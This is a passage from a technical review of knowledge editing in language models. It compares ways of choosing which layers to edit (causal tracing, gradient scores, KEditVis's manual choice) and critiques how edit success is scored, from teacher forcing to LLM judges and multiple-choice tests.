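Park and Jo compared traces with edits in two masked diffusion models, which fill in a row of blank positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The researchers used MEMIT to edit four neighbouring layers at a time throughout the model and compared the efficacy of the edits with the average trace. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA, so the layers with the strongest traces were also the best to edit. In Dream it was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the trace had faded.

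A faulty trace is unlikely to explain the result for Dream. Park and Jo also located recall by switching off MLP layers and by calculating how sensitive the answer was to each layer's output. The results of both methods had a correlation of 0.98 with the trace. All three methods seem to have found where Dream recalls facts, but this gave little indication of where to edit it.

LLaDA's correlation of 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether a fact's own trace predicts how well an edit to that fact will work. Park and Jo compared two averages, taken over different sets of facts. An average trace can match the average success of edits even if it is useless for choosing a layer for a particular fact. The windows also overlap, so neighbouring scores will be similar, which makes very high or very low correlations more likely.

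### Successful edits at traced layers

In several studies from 2026, researchers chose layers by tracing and edited them successfully. Kwon and colleagues used MEMIT to write 1,000 facts at once into the layers they had chosen this way. Llama 3.1 then predicted about 95% of the target tokens correctly, and OLMo-2 about 89%. The traced layers were therefore good enough, but Kwon and colleagues report no edits at other layers, so we can't tell whether tracing was needed.

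Friedman and Song compared eight bands of layers by running MEMIT on the same 1,000 CounterFact records in each. They chose layers 3 to 10 based on both the results and the trace. That band covers eight of Gemma's 26 layers, so the trace did not have to be very precise.

Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for tracing in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*. They studied Qwen2-Audio, which answers spoken questions, and added noise to the part of the recording that contained the subject. Then they edited the three layers with the strongest traces, one at a time. The scores are averages of efficacy, generalization and locality, out of 100.

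| Part of the model and word edited | Strongest trace | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, first word of the subject | 71.70 | 73.34 | 73.34 |
| Audio, last word of the subject | 71.05 | 70.76 | 68.49 |
| Text, first word of the subject | 51.77 | 32.33 | 51.54 |
| Text, last word of the subject | 56.47 | 57.63 | 63.88 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that tracing gives "actionable guidance" for choosing where to edit. The table supports this for the choice of word, since the first word in the audio part had the stronger trace and also gave better edits. It doesn't support the conclusion for the choice of layer, because the layer with the strongest trace gave the best edit in only two of the four rows. In the last row, the third-ranked layer beat the first by more than seven points. The table also has no results for layers with weak traces, so it can't show whether the top three were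 better than the rest.

### What an editor can learn from a trace

Tracing has been most useful for choosing the token. It drew attention to the subject's last token, and editing there works better on average than editing at other tokens. Park and Jo confirmed this in five masked diffusion models. But researchers had to try out edits to establish even this. In DiffuGPT, a small model with 355 million weights, the trace was strongest at the subject's first token, while edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last token and 62% at the first. Hase and colleagues point out that MLP and attention layers can both have large tracing effects, and that researchers likewise settled on MLP layers by comparing edits to both.

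A causal trace averaged over many facts gives a rough range of layers where edits usually work, but it doesn't reliably identify the best layer in that range or rule out layers outside it. Tracing a single fact adds almost nothing. The traces also didn't predict damage to similar subjects. In the table from Hase and colleagues, the traces and the choice of layer together explained at most 1.5% of the variation in locality.

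Tracing is also poorly suited to correcting mistakes, the main purpose of editing. *PRISM Edit* (2026), which extends tracing to facts that change over time, kept only the 533 records that the unedited model answered correctly, because the method needs a correct prediction to restore. If a model names the wrong chief executive, an editor could trace the wrong name instead, but the studies described here averaged their tracing results over correct answers.

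Testing edits at different layers directly avoids these problems. Park and Jo found that existing presets did not transfer reliably to their models, so they tried every window of four neighbouring layers on 500 facts and ranked the windows by efficacy and generalization. For Llama 3 8B they chose layers 1 to 4, which share only layer 4 with MEMIT's preset. They left locality out of the ranking because the windows with the best locality tended to under-edit.

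Hase and colleagues also checked how well the edited model could still predict the descriptions of the subject it had generated before the edit, such as continuations of "Paris is a". Later layers generally did better than early ones on this measure, and including it in the overall score shifted the best results towards the middle layers. Anyone running such a test therefore has to decide first how much damage to other knowledge they will accept in return for a successful edit.

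## One fixed layer, a layer for each fact, or a person's choice

Tracing a single fact barely helps an editor choose layers for it. That matters little if the same layers suit nearly every fact, but researchers disagree about whether they do. The four specialists who advised Chen and colleagues on KEditVis consider the choice of layers the most important setting in an edit, and Chen and colleagues object to presets because they don't vary with the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) argue in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* that one well-chosen layer per model does nearly as well as choosing separately for each fact.

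### The most that a separate choice could gain

Datta and colleagues tested this by editing each fact at every layer of three models. They used records from five datasets and edited with R-ROME, the corrected version of ROME from *Rebuilding ROME*. They recorded the layer with the highest efficacy for each fact and the single layer with the highest average efficacy over the whole dataset. They use "golden layer" to mean a fixed layer that performs nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. The table gives the efficacy of the best layer per fact, then that of the best fixed layer.

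| Dataset | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 100.00% / 99.93% | 96.91% / 96.67% | 99.97% / 97.63% |
| WikiBio | 88.97% / 82.56% | 100.00% / 99.12% | 92.96% / 85.38% |
| WikiRecent | 99.74% / 98.87% | 98.97% / 97.92% | 99.91% / 97.89% |
| CounterFact | 100.00% / 98.71% | 100.00% / 99.95% | 100.00% / 100.00% |

On the fifth dataset, WikiCounterfact, the best fixed layers scored 95%, 99% and 94%. The difference between the two ways of choosing a layer was not statistically significant in six of the 15 combinations in the paper's table, although its text lists only five.

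The size of the gap matters more than its statistical significance, because the best layer for each fact can never score below a fixed layer. Datta and colleagues chose the best layer by looking at the scores, so their result is an upper limit for any method or expert that has to choose without seeing them. On the records in the table, choosing a separate layer for each fact could have raised average efficacy by at most 7.6 percentage points. The limit was below 2.4 points in ten of the twelve combinations. The other two are both on WikiBio, whose targets are whole sentences from biographies.

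This limit applies only to efficacy, which leaves the least room for improvement. ROME scored high on it at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tested in GPT-J. Datta and colleagues did not compare choosing a layer for each fact with using a fixed layer on generalization or locality, where choosing per fact might help more. The best fixed layer also depends on which score is used. These are the layers that did best on ZsRE.

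| Score | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Generalization | 17 | 6 | 40 |
| Locality | 47 | 3 | 11 |
| Portability | 29 | 12 | 22 |
| Average of all four | 16 | 7 | 19 |

In GPT-2 XL, locality was highest at the last layer, layer 47, on all five datasets, probably because edits there tend to fail. An editor therefore has to decide how much each score counts before looking for a golden layer.

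All the accuracy scores are measured with teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the target answer after seeing the correct earlier tokens. A layer could therefore rank first even if the edited model would not generate the whole answer on its own.

### Finding a fixed layer without trying them all

An editor has to choose a layer before the new facts arrive. Datta and colleagues simulated this by choosing the layer on about a tenth of each dataset and testing it on the rest. The chosen layer's efficacy was usually within two points of the best layer's, and the largest loss was 4.4 points. They also chose the layer on one dataset and used it on another, which lowered the score by 1.8 points on average, though some losses were much larger. In Gemma 3, the layer chosen on ZsRE scored 71% on WikiBio, compared with 85% for the layer chosen on WikiBio's own records.

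Trying every layer is slow even on a small sample, so Datta and colleagues propose a shortcut called Layer Gradient Analysis, or LGA. It makes no edits. For each sample question *Q*, it computes two gradients for the MLP weights of each layer *L*: one for the loss on the model's old answer *K*, and one for the loss on the new answer *K′*. It then multiplies the two gradients entry by entry, adds up the products and sums the results over all the questions:

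score(L) = Σ ∇ℓ(Q, K)ᵀ ∇ℓ(Q, K′).

A layer scores high when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. The method uses a standard statistical rule to remove layers with extreme scores, then selects the highest-scoring layer that remains.

| Layer | Gradient for the old answer | Gradient for the new answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 7 |
| B | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 0 |
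| C | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.07 |

LGA would choose layer A, because the gradients in layer B are large but at right angles, and those in layer C are aligned but small.

Datta and colleagues justify the formula by the size of the update that an edit needs. Call the two gradients *g* and *g′*, and suppose the edit has to lower the new answer's loss by δ. To a first approximation, a weight change Δ alters that loss by *g′*ᵀΔ, so the shortest change that does the job has length δ/‖*g′*‖. The score φ = *g*ᵀ*g′* can't exceed ‖*g*‖‖*g′*‖. If *G* is the largest ‖*g*‖ of any layer and φ is positive, it follows that

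‖Δ‖ = δ/‖g′‖ ≤ δG/φ.

A high score thus guarantees that a small change is enough, and a small change should do less damage elsewhere. But the exact length of the change, δ/‖*g′*‖, depends only on the new answer. If the only goal were a small change, the editor could pick the layer with the largest ‖*g′*‖ and ignore the old answer.

Datta and colleagues tried that simpler rule on WikiBio. In GPT-2 XL, editing the layer it selected gave 41% efficacy, compared with 75% for LGA's layer. In Llama 2 and Gemma 3, the two rules gave identical results. It isn't clear from the derivation why the old answer's gradient helped only in GPT-2 XL.

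The next table compares LGA's layers on ZsRE with layers chosen by causal tracing and with the mean of three layers picked at random.

| Model | Layer chosen by | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Tracing | 96.7% | 74.7% | 96.1% | 48.4% | 78.9% |
| | Chance | 85.4% | 59.2% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 72.4% |
| | LGA | 98.5% | 81.5% | 95.4% | 47.6% | 80.8% |
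| Llama 2 7B | Tracing | 95.9% | 88.6% | 99.2% | 58.3% | 85.5% |
| | Chance | 95.8% | 81.2% | 98.9% | 56.5% | 83.1% |
| | LGA | 96.3% | 89.9% | 99.3% | 59.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Tracing | 85.8% | 70.4% | 94.2% | 49.9% | 75.1% |
| | Chance | 82.0% | 76.9% | 79.9% | 44.7% | 70.9% |
| | LGA | 95.4% | 88.0% | 77.4% | 52.0% | 78.2% |

LGA had the highest average in each model, but its lead over tracing was small in the first two. In Gemma 3, it scored 10 points higher than tracing on efficacy and 18 points higher on generalization, but 17 points lower on locality, where it fell below even the random layers. An editor who cared most about leaving other facts unchanged would have done better with the traced layer.

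LGA did not always give the best results either. Tracing gave a better overall score than LGA on WikiBio with EMMET, an editing method that combines ideas from ROME and MEMIT. On WikiRecent, an older gradient method called SaLEM did better than LGA in GPT-2 XL with all three editing methods tried.

The stronger argument for LGA is its speed. In GPT-2 XL, it was 30 to over 60 times as fast as testing an edit at every layer, while tracing sometimes took as long as that full search.

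### Choosing layers from a single fact

KEditVis offers two ways to choose layers for a single fact, both of which Chen and colleagues took from 2024 papers. Neither needs a sample of other facts or any trial edits.

The cosine-similarity method looks for layers that change the hidden state a lot. A program runs the statement of the fact through the model and records the hidden state as it enters each MLP layer, *x*, and as it leaves, *y*. It then computes

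cos = x·y / (|x| |y|).

A value near 1 means the layer barely changed the direction of the hidden state, while a value near 0 means it turned the state by about a right angle. In this method, a low value counts as a sign that the layer contributed more to processing the fact. The editor picks two layers with low values as the first and last of the range to edit.

This calculation doesn't use the answer, so a layer might score low because it handles grammar or the general topic. KEditVis's display can also make small differences look important. It gives each layer a bar whose length is proportional to 1 − tanh(6·cos), so a similarity of 0 produces a full bar, 0.05 a bar of 71% and 0.2 a bar of 17%. Chen and colleagues chose this scale because several layers often have values very close to zero, which would be hard to tell apart on an ordinary scale.

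The token-projection method does use the answer to choose layers. After each MLP layer, the program converts the hidden state at the subject's token into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, as if that layer were the model's last, and lists the five most likely tokens. The editor looks for the two layers where the answer's tokens have the highest probability and edits the range between them. KEditVis can draw the same chart for the last token of the prompt, which shows how the model's prediction of the next word changes from layer to layer.

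Sometimes the answer never appears among the top five tokens, so the method gives no range. An early appearance can also mislead, as "Seattle" did in the Space Needle prompts that Benz and colleagues examined.

Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, turned token projection into an automatic choice for each edit. Their models answer questions about images. At the last token of the question, their program computes the probability of the new answer just before and just after each MLP layer, and scores the layer by

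c(l) = log P_after − log P_before.

It then edits the highest-scoring layers in the upper half of the model. Because the score uses logarithms, it depends on relative increases, so a layer that raises the new answer's probability from 1% to 4% ranks above one that raises it from 20% to 30%. Unlike causal tracing, the calculation works even when the model answers incorrectly, so it suits correcting mistakes. It took about 5 milliseconds per input, compared with six to ten minutes for tracing.

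Gu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing layers for the same editing network, which they adapted from MEND.

| Layers edited | Edit question | Rewordings | Unrelated text questions | Related questions about the image | Other details of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.77% | 93.09% | 96.43% | 70.90% | 19.83% |
| Chosen by tracing | 95.22% | 93.33% | 96.78% | 75.01% | 17.43% |
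| Chosen for each input | 96.00% | 91.09% | 95.90% | 76.25% | 19.66% |

The first, second and fourth columns of scores measure whether the edit worked, and the other two measure whether answers that should not change stayed the same. Gu and colleagues credit choosing layers for each input with the best generalization, meaning the score on related questions. But most of that 5.4-point gain came from moving the edit out of the last three layers, since editing the traced layers already gained 4.1 points. Choosing layers for each input added 1.2 points on related questions and lost 2.2 on rewordings.

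Gu and colleagues report no significance tests and did not search for the best fixed layers, so the table can't show that inputs need their own layers. The caption names Gemma 3 4B, but two rows match figures the paper gives elsewhere for InternVL3.5 8B.

### How many layers to change

Datta and colleagues changed one layer per edit, whereas MEMIT runs a single search and spreads the resulting change across five or six layers. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that spreading the change makes edits less accurate.

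They first inserted each layer's share into that layer's output, without changing any weights, and measured how much the target's probability rose. The last layer's share raised it by nearly 1, and the first layer's by less than 0.1 in all three models. This is weak evidence against sharing, because MEMIT relies on the shares' combined effect, so no single share has to produce the answer.

In a second, more informative experiment, Li and colleagues ran a separate search for each layer, updated the layers in order from the lowest, and counted how many steps each search took to bring the loss below 0.05.

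| Model and layers | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 13–17 | 16.37 | 8.43 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 | – |
| GPT-J, 3–8 | 10.47 | 1.68 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, 4–8 | 25.00 | 11.10 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | – |

After two layers had changed, almost none of the edit remained for the other layers. Li and colleagues therefore propose BLUE, which runs a separate search for the first and last layers of the preset and does not change the layers between them.

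They applied it to four locate-then-edit methods, writing 2,000 facts in batches of 100, and 86 of the 96 scores improved. On CounterFact with Llama 3 8B, MEMIT's efficacy rose from 66% to nearly 100% and its locality from 52% to 84%. AlphaEdit, which was already at 99% efficacy, gained 7 points of locality. AlphaEdit's scores hardly changed on GPT-J.

Li and colleagues copied the scores of the unmodified methods from the AlphaEdit paper instead of running them again, so some of the difference may come from the set-up. The largest gains were for methods that were breaking down under thousands of edits, so the gain from correcting a single fact is likely to be smaller. In another test on Llama 3, layers 4 and 8 gave the best results for all four methods.

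The right number of layers probably depends on the method. ROME writes the full change into one layer, which explains why Datta and colleagues did so well with one. MEMIT writes only part of the change at each layer and needs at least two.

### Choosing layers by hand in KEditVis

KEditVis lets a person choose which layers to edit and how many. Chen and colleagues designed it over a year of regular online meetings with the four specialists. Two were language-processing researchers who knew editing methods well, and two worked on visualisation for machine learning. One of the language-processing researchers complained that automatic methods "make it difficult to target the layers most suitable for editing". The specialists also wanted to be able to undo an edit and to see individual answers, because automatic scoring sometimes marked correct ones as wrong. The tool is meant for sessions of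 1 to 100 facts.

The user starts with a chat window, or with a graph of related facts that the tool builds from a keyword. After finding an answer to change, they enter the new fact and have the tool generate test prompts. The tool then draws the cosine and token charts side by side, and the user clicks on them to mark one or more ranges of layers. A "Recommend" button proposes shorter ranges, using as end points pairs of layers from the half of the marked range with the lowest cosine similarity.

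"Compare" tries every range and lists the scores in a table. The scores include efficacy, generalization, locality on neighbourhood prompts and the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. Two others measure how well the model's text agrees with references such as Wikipedia and how varied its wording is. The user can open any row to read the answers, apply one range to the model, and edit again or go back. A scatter plot shows how far the hidden states for about 1,000 other prompts have moved.

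Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with the iPhone edit. The cosine chart had long bars at layers 6 and 12, so their user marked layers 6 to 12 and asked for recommendations. Editing all of these layers over-edited the model and gave the lowest score for varied wording. Editing only layers 6 and 7 also gave poor results, with phrases such as "windows phone" in the output.

The user applied the edit to layers 6 to 10, which did well on most scores, but the edited model attributed the iPod to Microsoft. The user then entered a second fact, "iPod is a product released by Apple", and compared three layer ranges for it. Editing layers 6 to 8 with this fact restored the right answer and raised locality considerably, but slightly lowered the two scores for generated text.

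The second edit was almost certain to improve the locality score, because it taught the model the answer to a neighbourhood prompt used in the tests. The user would have needed to ask about other Apple products to find out whether it had undone the wider damage. The range of layers that worked for this edit included layers 6 and 7, which the user had just judged unsuitable for the iPhone fact. Either the two facts need different layers, or the user judged from too few trials.

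In the second demonstration, the user corrected a model that didn't know who won the first Turing Award. Editing layers 10 to 12 gave the best result. Editing layer 4 or layer 10 alone gave the worst, even though these layers had the most prominent cosine bars, so a long bar doesn't mean that editing that layer alone will work.

After the edit, the token chart showed "Alan" emerging as the answer in the final layers. The first winner was Alan Perlis, but "Alan" also begins "Alan Turing", and "Turing" was among the likely tokens in many of the later layers. The user can't tell the two names apart from a chart of single tokens and still has to read the full answer.

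Three specialists, one of whom had helped design the tool, then tried it and praised it. One of the three said the finding about too many layers matched their own earlier research.

### The user study

Chen and colleagues then asked 12 people to choose layers for three edits, about the iPhone's maker, US presidents and the Turing Award. Six were experts in knowledge editing, three knew the basics and three had never done it. Participants tried an average of 5.8 layer ranges per edit and named the one they thought best. They rated the tool 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where a score above 80 is in the top tenth.

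Chen and colleagues compared the participants' choices with three baselines: the MEMIT preset, a single range that a program chose by cosine similarity, and the best performer when the program tried its top six candidates by the same measure. The table gives the mean score of the participants' choices and the baseline scores implied by the reported differences.

| Task and score | Participants | Preset | Automatic choice | Best of six automatic choices |
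|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 0.683 | 0.390 | 0.610 | Comparable |
| US presidents | 0.747 | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.710 |
| Turing Award, combined editing score | – | Comparable | Comparable | Comparable |
| Turing Award, agreement with references | 0.692 | Comparable | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Turing Award, variety of wording | 5.243 | 4.640 | 4.780 | 4.780 |

Every difference given as a number in the table was statistically significant at *p* < 0.001. The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's *d* (the mean difference divided by the standard deviation), were all well above 0.8, the conventional threshold for a large effect. Against the preset, *d* was 12.7 in the iPhone task and 6.6 in the presidents task, and against the automatic choice it was 3.2 in both. In the Turing Award task, *d* ranged from 1.5 to 2.1.

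These values mostly reflect how similar the participants' results were. Suppose that 11 of 12 people beat a baseline by the same amount *x* and the twelfth only equals it. The mean gain is 11*x*/12 and its standard error is *x*/12, so the *t* statistic is exactly 11 whatever the size of *x*. Chen and colleagues report *t* = 11.000 against the automatic choice in the first two tasks. The means also fit this pattern if eleven people scored 0.69 and one scored 0.61 for the iPhone, and eleven scored 0.75 and one scored 0.71 for the presidents.

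Nearly everyone therefore ended up with the same score, and quite possibly the same layers. The statistics show that another user would probably reach that score on these three facts, but three facts are too few to show that people would beat a program on others.

The best-of-six baseline is the fairest comparison, since the participants also tried about six ranges and could see the scores before choosing. People tied with it on the iPhone, beat it by 0.037 on the presidents, and tied on the combined score for the Turing Award, though they did better there on the two scores for generated text. So much of their large advantage over the preset may have come from trying several ranges and keeping the best, which a program can also do.

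The participants may also have had help from the session's introduction, which included use cases of the tool. The iPhone and Turing Award tasks came from the published demonstrations, and if the introduction used the same examples, some participants had already seen which ranges worked.

The tool previews each range on all the test prompts, and Chen and colleagues scored the final choices and the baselines on "the same testing benchmark". In the main text, they don't mention holding any prompts back from the participants. If they held none back, the participants and the best-of-six program both chose ranges that happened to suit those prompts, and both would score better on them than on new wordings.

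The preset's score of 0.39 on the iPhone is still a reason to check default layers before using them. But a preset is not the same as the best fixed range, and the study didn't include a range found by a search like that of Datta and colleagues. A test of human judgement would need to compare people with a program on several dozen facts. The program would start from the best fixed range and have as many attempts as the people, and the final scores would come from prompts that neither had seen.

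## Scoring whether the fact changed

Researchers use at least five scores to judge whether a model gives the new answer after an algorithm has rewritten its weights. The same edit can succeed on one score and fail on another. Each score can measure either efficacy or generalization.

### Five scores for one answer

The easiest test to pass compares the new answer with the old one. *FisherEdit* computes the average negative log-probability of an answer *a*, with *T* tokens, after a prompt *q*:

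ℓ(a | q) = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(aₜ | q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁).

An edit succeeds if ℓ(new | q) < ℓ(old | q), and efficacy is the share of edits that succeed. Suppose that, given the prompt "The iPhone is made by", the edited model assigns a probability of 3% to "Microsoft", 1% to "Apple" and 40% to "a". The edit counts as a success, even though the model would not answer "Microsoft".

A stricter score requires the target to be the model's most probable continuation, so that target = argmax P(y | q). Baghel and colleagues scored their 1,000-fact runs this way. The rule is simple for a one-token target, but a longer target also needs a rule for its later tokens.

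Many studies use teacher forcing for this. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a program appends the correct answer *y* to the question *x* and runs the model once over the whole text. The score is the share of the answer's *L* tokens that the model predicts correctly:

score = (1/L) Σⱼ 1[ argmax P(v | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) = yⱼ ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the target is "April 1st", split into the tokens "April", "1" and "st", and the model would answer "April 2nd". It predicts "April" correctly and then "2" instead of "1". The program supplies the correct "1" anyway, after which the model predicts "st". The wrong date has scored two out of three.

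In autoregressive decoding, the model predicts each token from only the prompt and its own earlier tokens, so ŷⱼ = argmax P(v | x, ŷ₁ … ŷⱼ₋₁). Exact match compares the generated text with the target, but studies differ on whether the output must equal the target, begin with it or just contain it. Alternatively, an LLM judge takes the question, the target and the output, and labels the output correct or incorrect.

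Yang and colleagues, who built QAEdit, give an example where these scores disagree. The question was "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?" and the target was "April 1st". The edited model answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

| Score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| New answer more likely than the old one | Almost certainly a success |
| Target is the top prediction | Success |
| Token match under teacher forcing | 100% |
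| Output cut to the target's length equals the target | Success |
| Output contains the target | Success |
| Whole output equals the target | Failure |
| LLM judge reads the output cut to the target's length | Correct |
| LLM judge reads the whole output | Incorrect |

Most of these verdicts follow from the fact that the model always generated the most probable next token. If an output begins with "April 1st", every token of the target was the top prediction in turn. Only a score that takes the rest of the sentence into account can detect the error.

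Speed helps to explain why teacher forcing became so common. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that scoring took 3 seconds with teacher forcing and just under two minutes with ordinary generation. The paper estimates that an LLM judge grading one answer at a time would have needed almost eleven hours, though the team ran a hundred requests in parallel.

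### The same edits under two kinds of scoring

Yang and colleagues scored the same edits in two ways. In the conventional method, they gave the model the bare question, used teacher forcing, cut the output to the target's length and calculated the share of tokens that matched the target. In the realistic method, they put a short instruction before the question, let the model generate until it stopped, and had GPT-4o mini judge the answer. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model and used only QAEdit questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly.

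These are the efficacy scores on QAEdit for Llama 2 7B.

| Method | Conventional scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |

The realistic scores averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Results were similar for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the average across all three models was 38.9%. WISE and GRACE, which were among the best methods under conventional scoring, were the two worst under realistic scoring.

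QAEdit's questions are somewhat harder than those in older datasets, but this explains little of the drop. The average for the same methods and models also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Average generalization on QAEdit fell from 77.9% to 35.1%.

A few scores rose, including ROME's generalization on CounterFact with Llama 3, which went from 42% to 49%. CounterFact's rewordings often begin with unrelated text, so the added instruction may have made it clearer that the model should answer a question.

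### One change at a time

To find the cause of the drop, Yang and colleagues changed the conditions one by one on 3,000 QAEdit records with Llama 3 8B. These are the results for ROME.

| Change | Efficacy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional scoring | 0.985 | – |
| Instruction before the question | 0.930 | 0.055 |
| Autoregressive decoding | 0.851 | 0.079 |
| LLM judge instead of token match | 0.783 | 0.068 |
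| Model stops by itself | 0.556 | 0.227 |

The instruction is a request to answer the question, with labels for the question and the answer. It probably lowers the score because text before the subject changes the subject's key.

Autoregressive decoding lowers the score further because an early mistake affects everything after it. A model that begins with the wrong first name will probably continue with the wrong surname, whereas teacher forcing would have supplied the right first name. The judge then gives no credit for partly correct answers, which token matching does.

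The largest drop comes from letting the model generate text until it stops on its own. Given the question of who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model generated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name. Another output gave the target, the boxer Mary Kom, followed by an irrelevant remark about the Olympics. ROME's search rewards only the target's tokens, so the edit does not train the model to stop after them. Yang and colleagues leave improving how edited models stop to future work.

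The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. Without the instruction, switching to autoregressive decoding lowered ROME's score only from 0.985 to 0.967, and using the judge lowered it to 0.954. Natural stopping then cut it to 0.478. Adding the instruction at that point raised the score by 7.8 points to 0.556, probably because a question-and-answer layout encourages a short answer. Adding it first had lowered the score by 5.5 points. Natural stopping caused the largest drop in both orders.

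The study also contains a discrepancy. On the full set of 10,467 questions for Llama 3, ROME scored 0.691 under what look like the same realistic conditions. Random sampling is very unlikely to produce a difference that large with 3,000 records. The stopping rule might explain it. Yang and colleagues list a full stop and a line break among the signals that end an answer in the realistic set-up, but for the controlled experiment they mention only the end-of-text marker, as an example. If the stopping rule is the reason, cutting an answer at the first full stop would recover a good part of the loss.

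### Right answers marked wrong, and the reverse

String matching can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) scored unedited models' factual answers in two ways. A string-matching rule counted an answer as correct only if the output began with the reference answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. An LLM judge scored the outputs by their meaning.

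| Unedited model | Output begins with the answer | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 14.6% | 21.7% |
| GPT-J | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 52.8% |

For Llama 3, the judge accepted nearly twice as many answers as the string rule. One output named "the Boeing Company" as the maker of a Boeing aircraft, which fails the rule because it begins with "the".

Accepting any output that contains the target causes the opposite error. In the examples that Baser and colleagues wrote for their judge, "It's not jazz" contains the word "jazz", and a sentence about a German foreign minister contains "German" without saying what language the subject of the question spoke. Jung, Son and Lim (2026) use this lenient rule in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, but they also had GPT-4o grade the answers. Under GPT-4o's grading, the efficacy of their method, GLIME,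 fell from 83.0% to 77.5%, and its generalization from 80.0% to 74.6%.

Both errors can occur in one experiment. When Gu and colleagues scored edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit got 78.0% by exact match and 84.4% from the judge, while another method, RLEdit, got 72.5% by exact match and only 58.9% from the judge. They note that most targets have fewer than five tokens, but the usual judging set-up allows answers of up to 512. RLEdit may have scored lower with the judge because its models often followed the right answer with rambling text, though Gu and colleagues don't break the failures down.

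### How far to trust a judge

A judge's verdict depends on its instructions. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to reject an answer that repeats itself, so the Röntgen answer fails. Baser and colleagues told their judge that repetition alone does not make a correct answer wrong, so the same output would pass. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of ROME's failures were due only to repetition, which a user might well tolerate.

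The two sets of instructions also differ on answers that add something wrong. Yang's judge must reject "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as the names of Barack Obama's children, while Baser's must accept "a striker, but he's also a midfielder" when the reference answer is "midfielder". Baser and colleagues wrote that rule for unedited models, where it does little harm. After an edit that changed a player's position from striker to midfielder, a judge following the rule would accept an answer that still includes the old fact.

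*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses a finer scale, from 0 to 5. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gives a short reason before the score and chooses the lower score when in doubt. In an example that scored 0, the model first stated the edited fact, then took it back and answered from its original knowledge. Searching the text for the new fact would have counted this answer as a success.

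There is little evidence that judges agree with people. Yang and colleagues report that their check with human raters favoured the judge over exact match, but give no figures. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* also compares its judge with human ratings. Baser and colleagues accept that their judge makes mistakes and suggest that people inspect ambiguous cases. Without a known error rate, a difference of two or three points between editing methods could come from the judge's errors.

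*CRANE* (2026), which edits models that write out their reasoning and take images as well as text, describes cases in which an edit counts as successful under teacher forcing but the model's reasoning contradicts it. Its main score therefore requires both a correct answer and a judge's confirmation that the written reasoning uses the edited fact. This excludes answers that were right for another reason, but it could also fail a sound edit, because a model may use a fact without writing it down.

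### The multiple-choice test

Gu and colleagues argue that all of these scores can miss a failure in which a model gives the new answer when asked directly but still selects the old one when offered both. They wrote 1,000 ZsRE facts into Llama 3 8B and turned each edited question into a multiple-choice question. For example, the unedited model credited "Aubert" with discovering the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit was meant to replace that answer with "John Russell Hind". The test offered both names, in some runs with a third option for being unsure.

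They compared AlphaEdit with RLEdit, which trains a second network to produce edits, and UltraEdit, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model chose the new answer.

| Model | Teacher forcing | Exact match | LLM judge | Chose the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.74% | 18.10% | 34.00% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16% | 78.00% | 84.40% | 79.4% |
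| RLEdit | 93.60% | 72.50% | 58.90% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.88% | 58.50% | 56.60% | 37.3% |

"Surface compliance" refers to cases in which a model generates the new answer but doesn't choose it in a multiple-choice question. The clearest evidence comes from editing with RLEdit, which raised exact match by 54 points but the multiple-choice score by only 8. After editing, the model generated the target for 72.5% of questions and chose it for 41.9%. If both scores cover the same 1,000 questions, at least 30.6% of them must be cases of surface compliance.

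The table doesn't support Gu and colleagues' description of the problem as pervasive, because the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer slightly more often than it generated it. The table also shows RLEdit and UltraEdit doing slightly better than the unedited model on the multiple-choice test, though Gu and colleagues write that both did worse.

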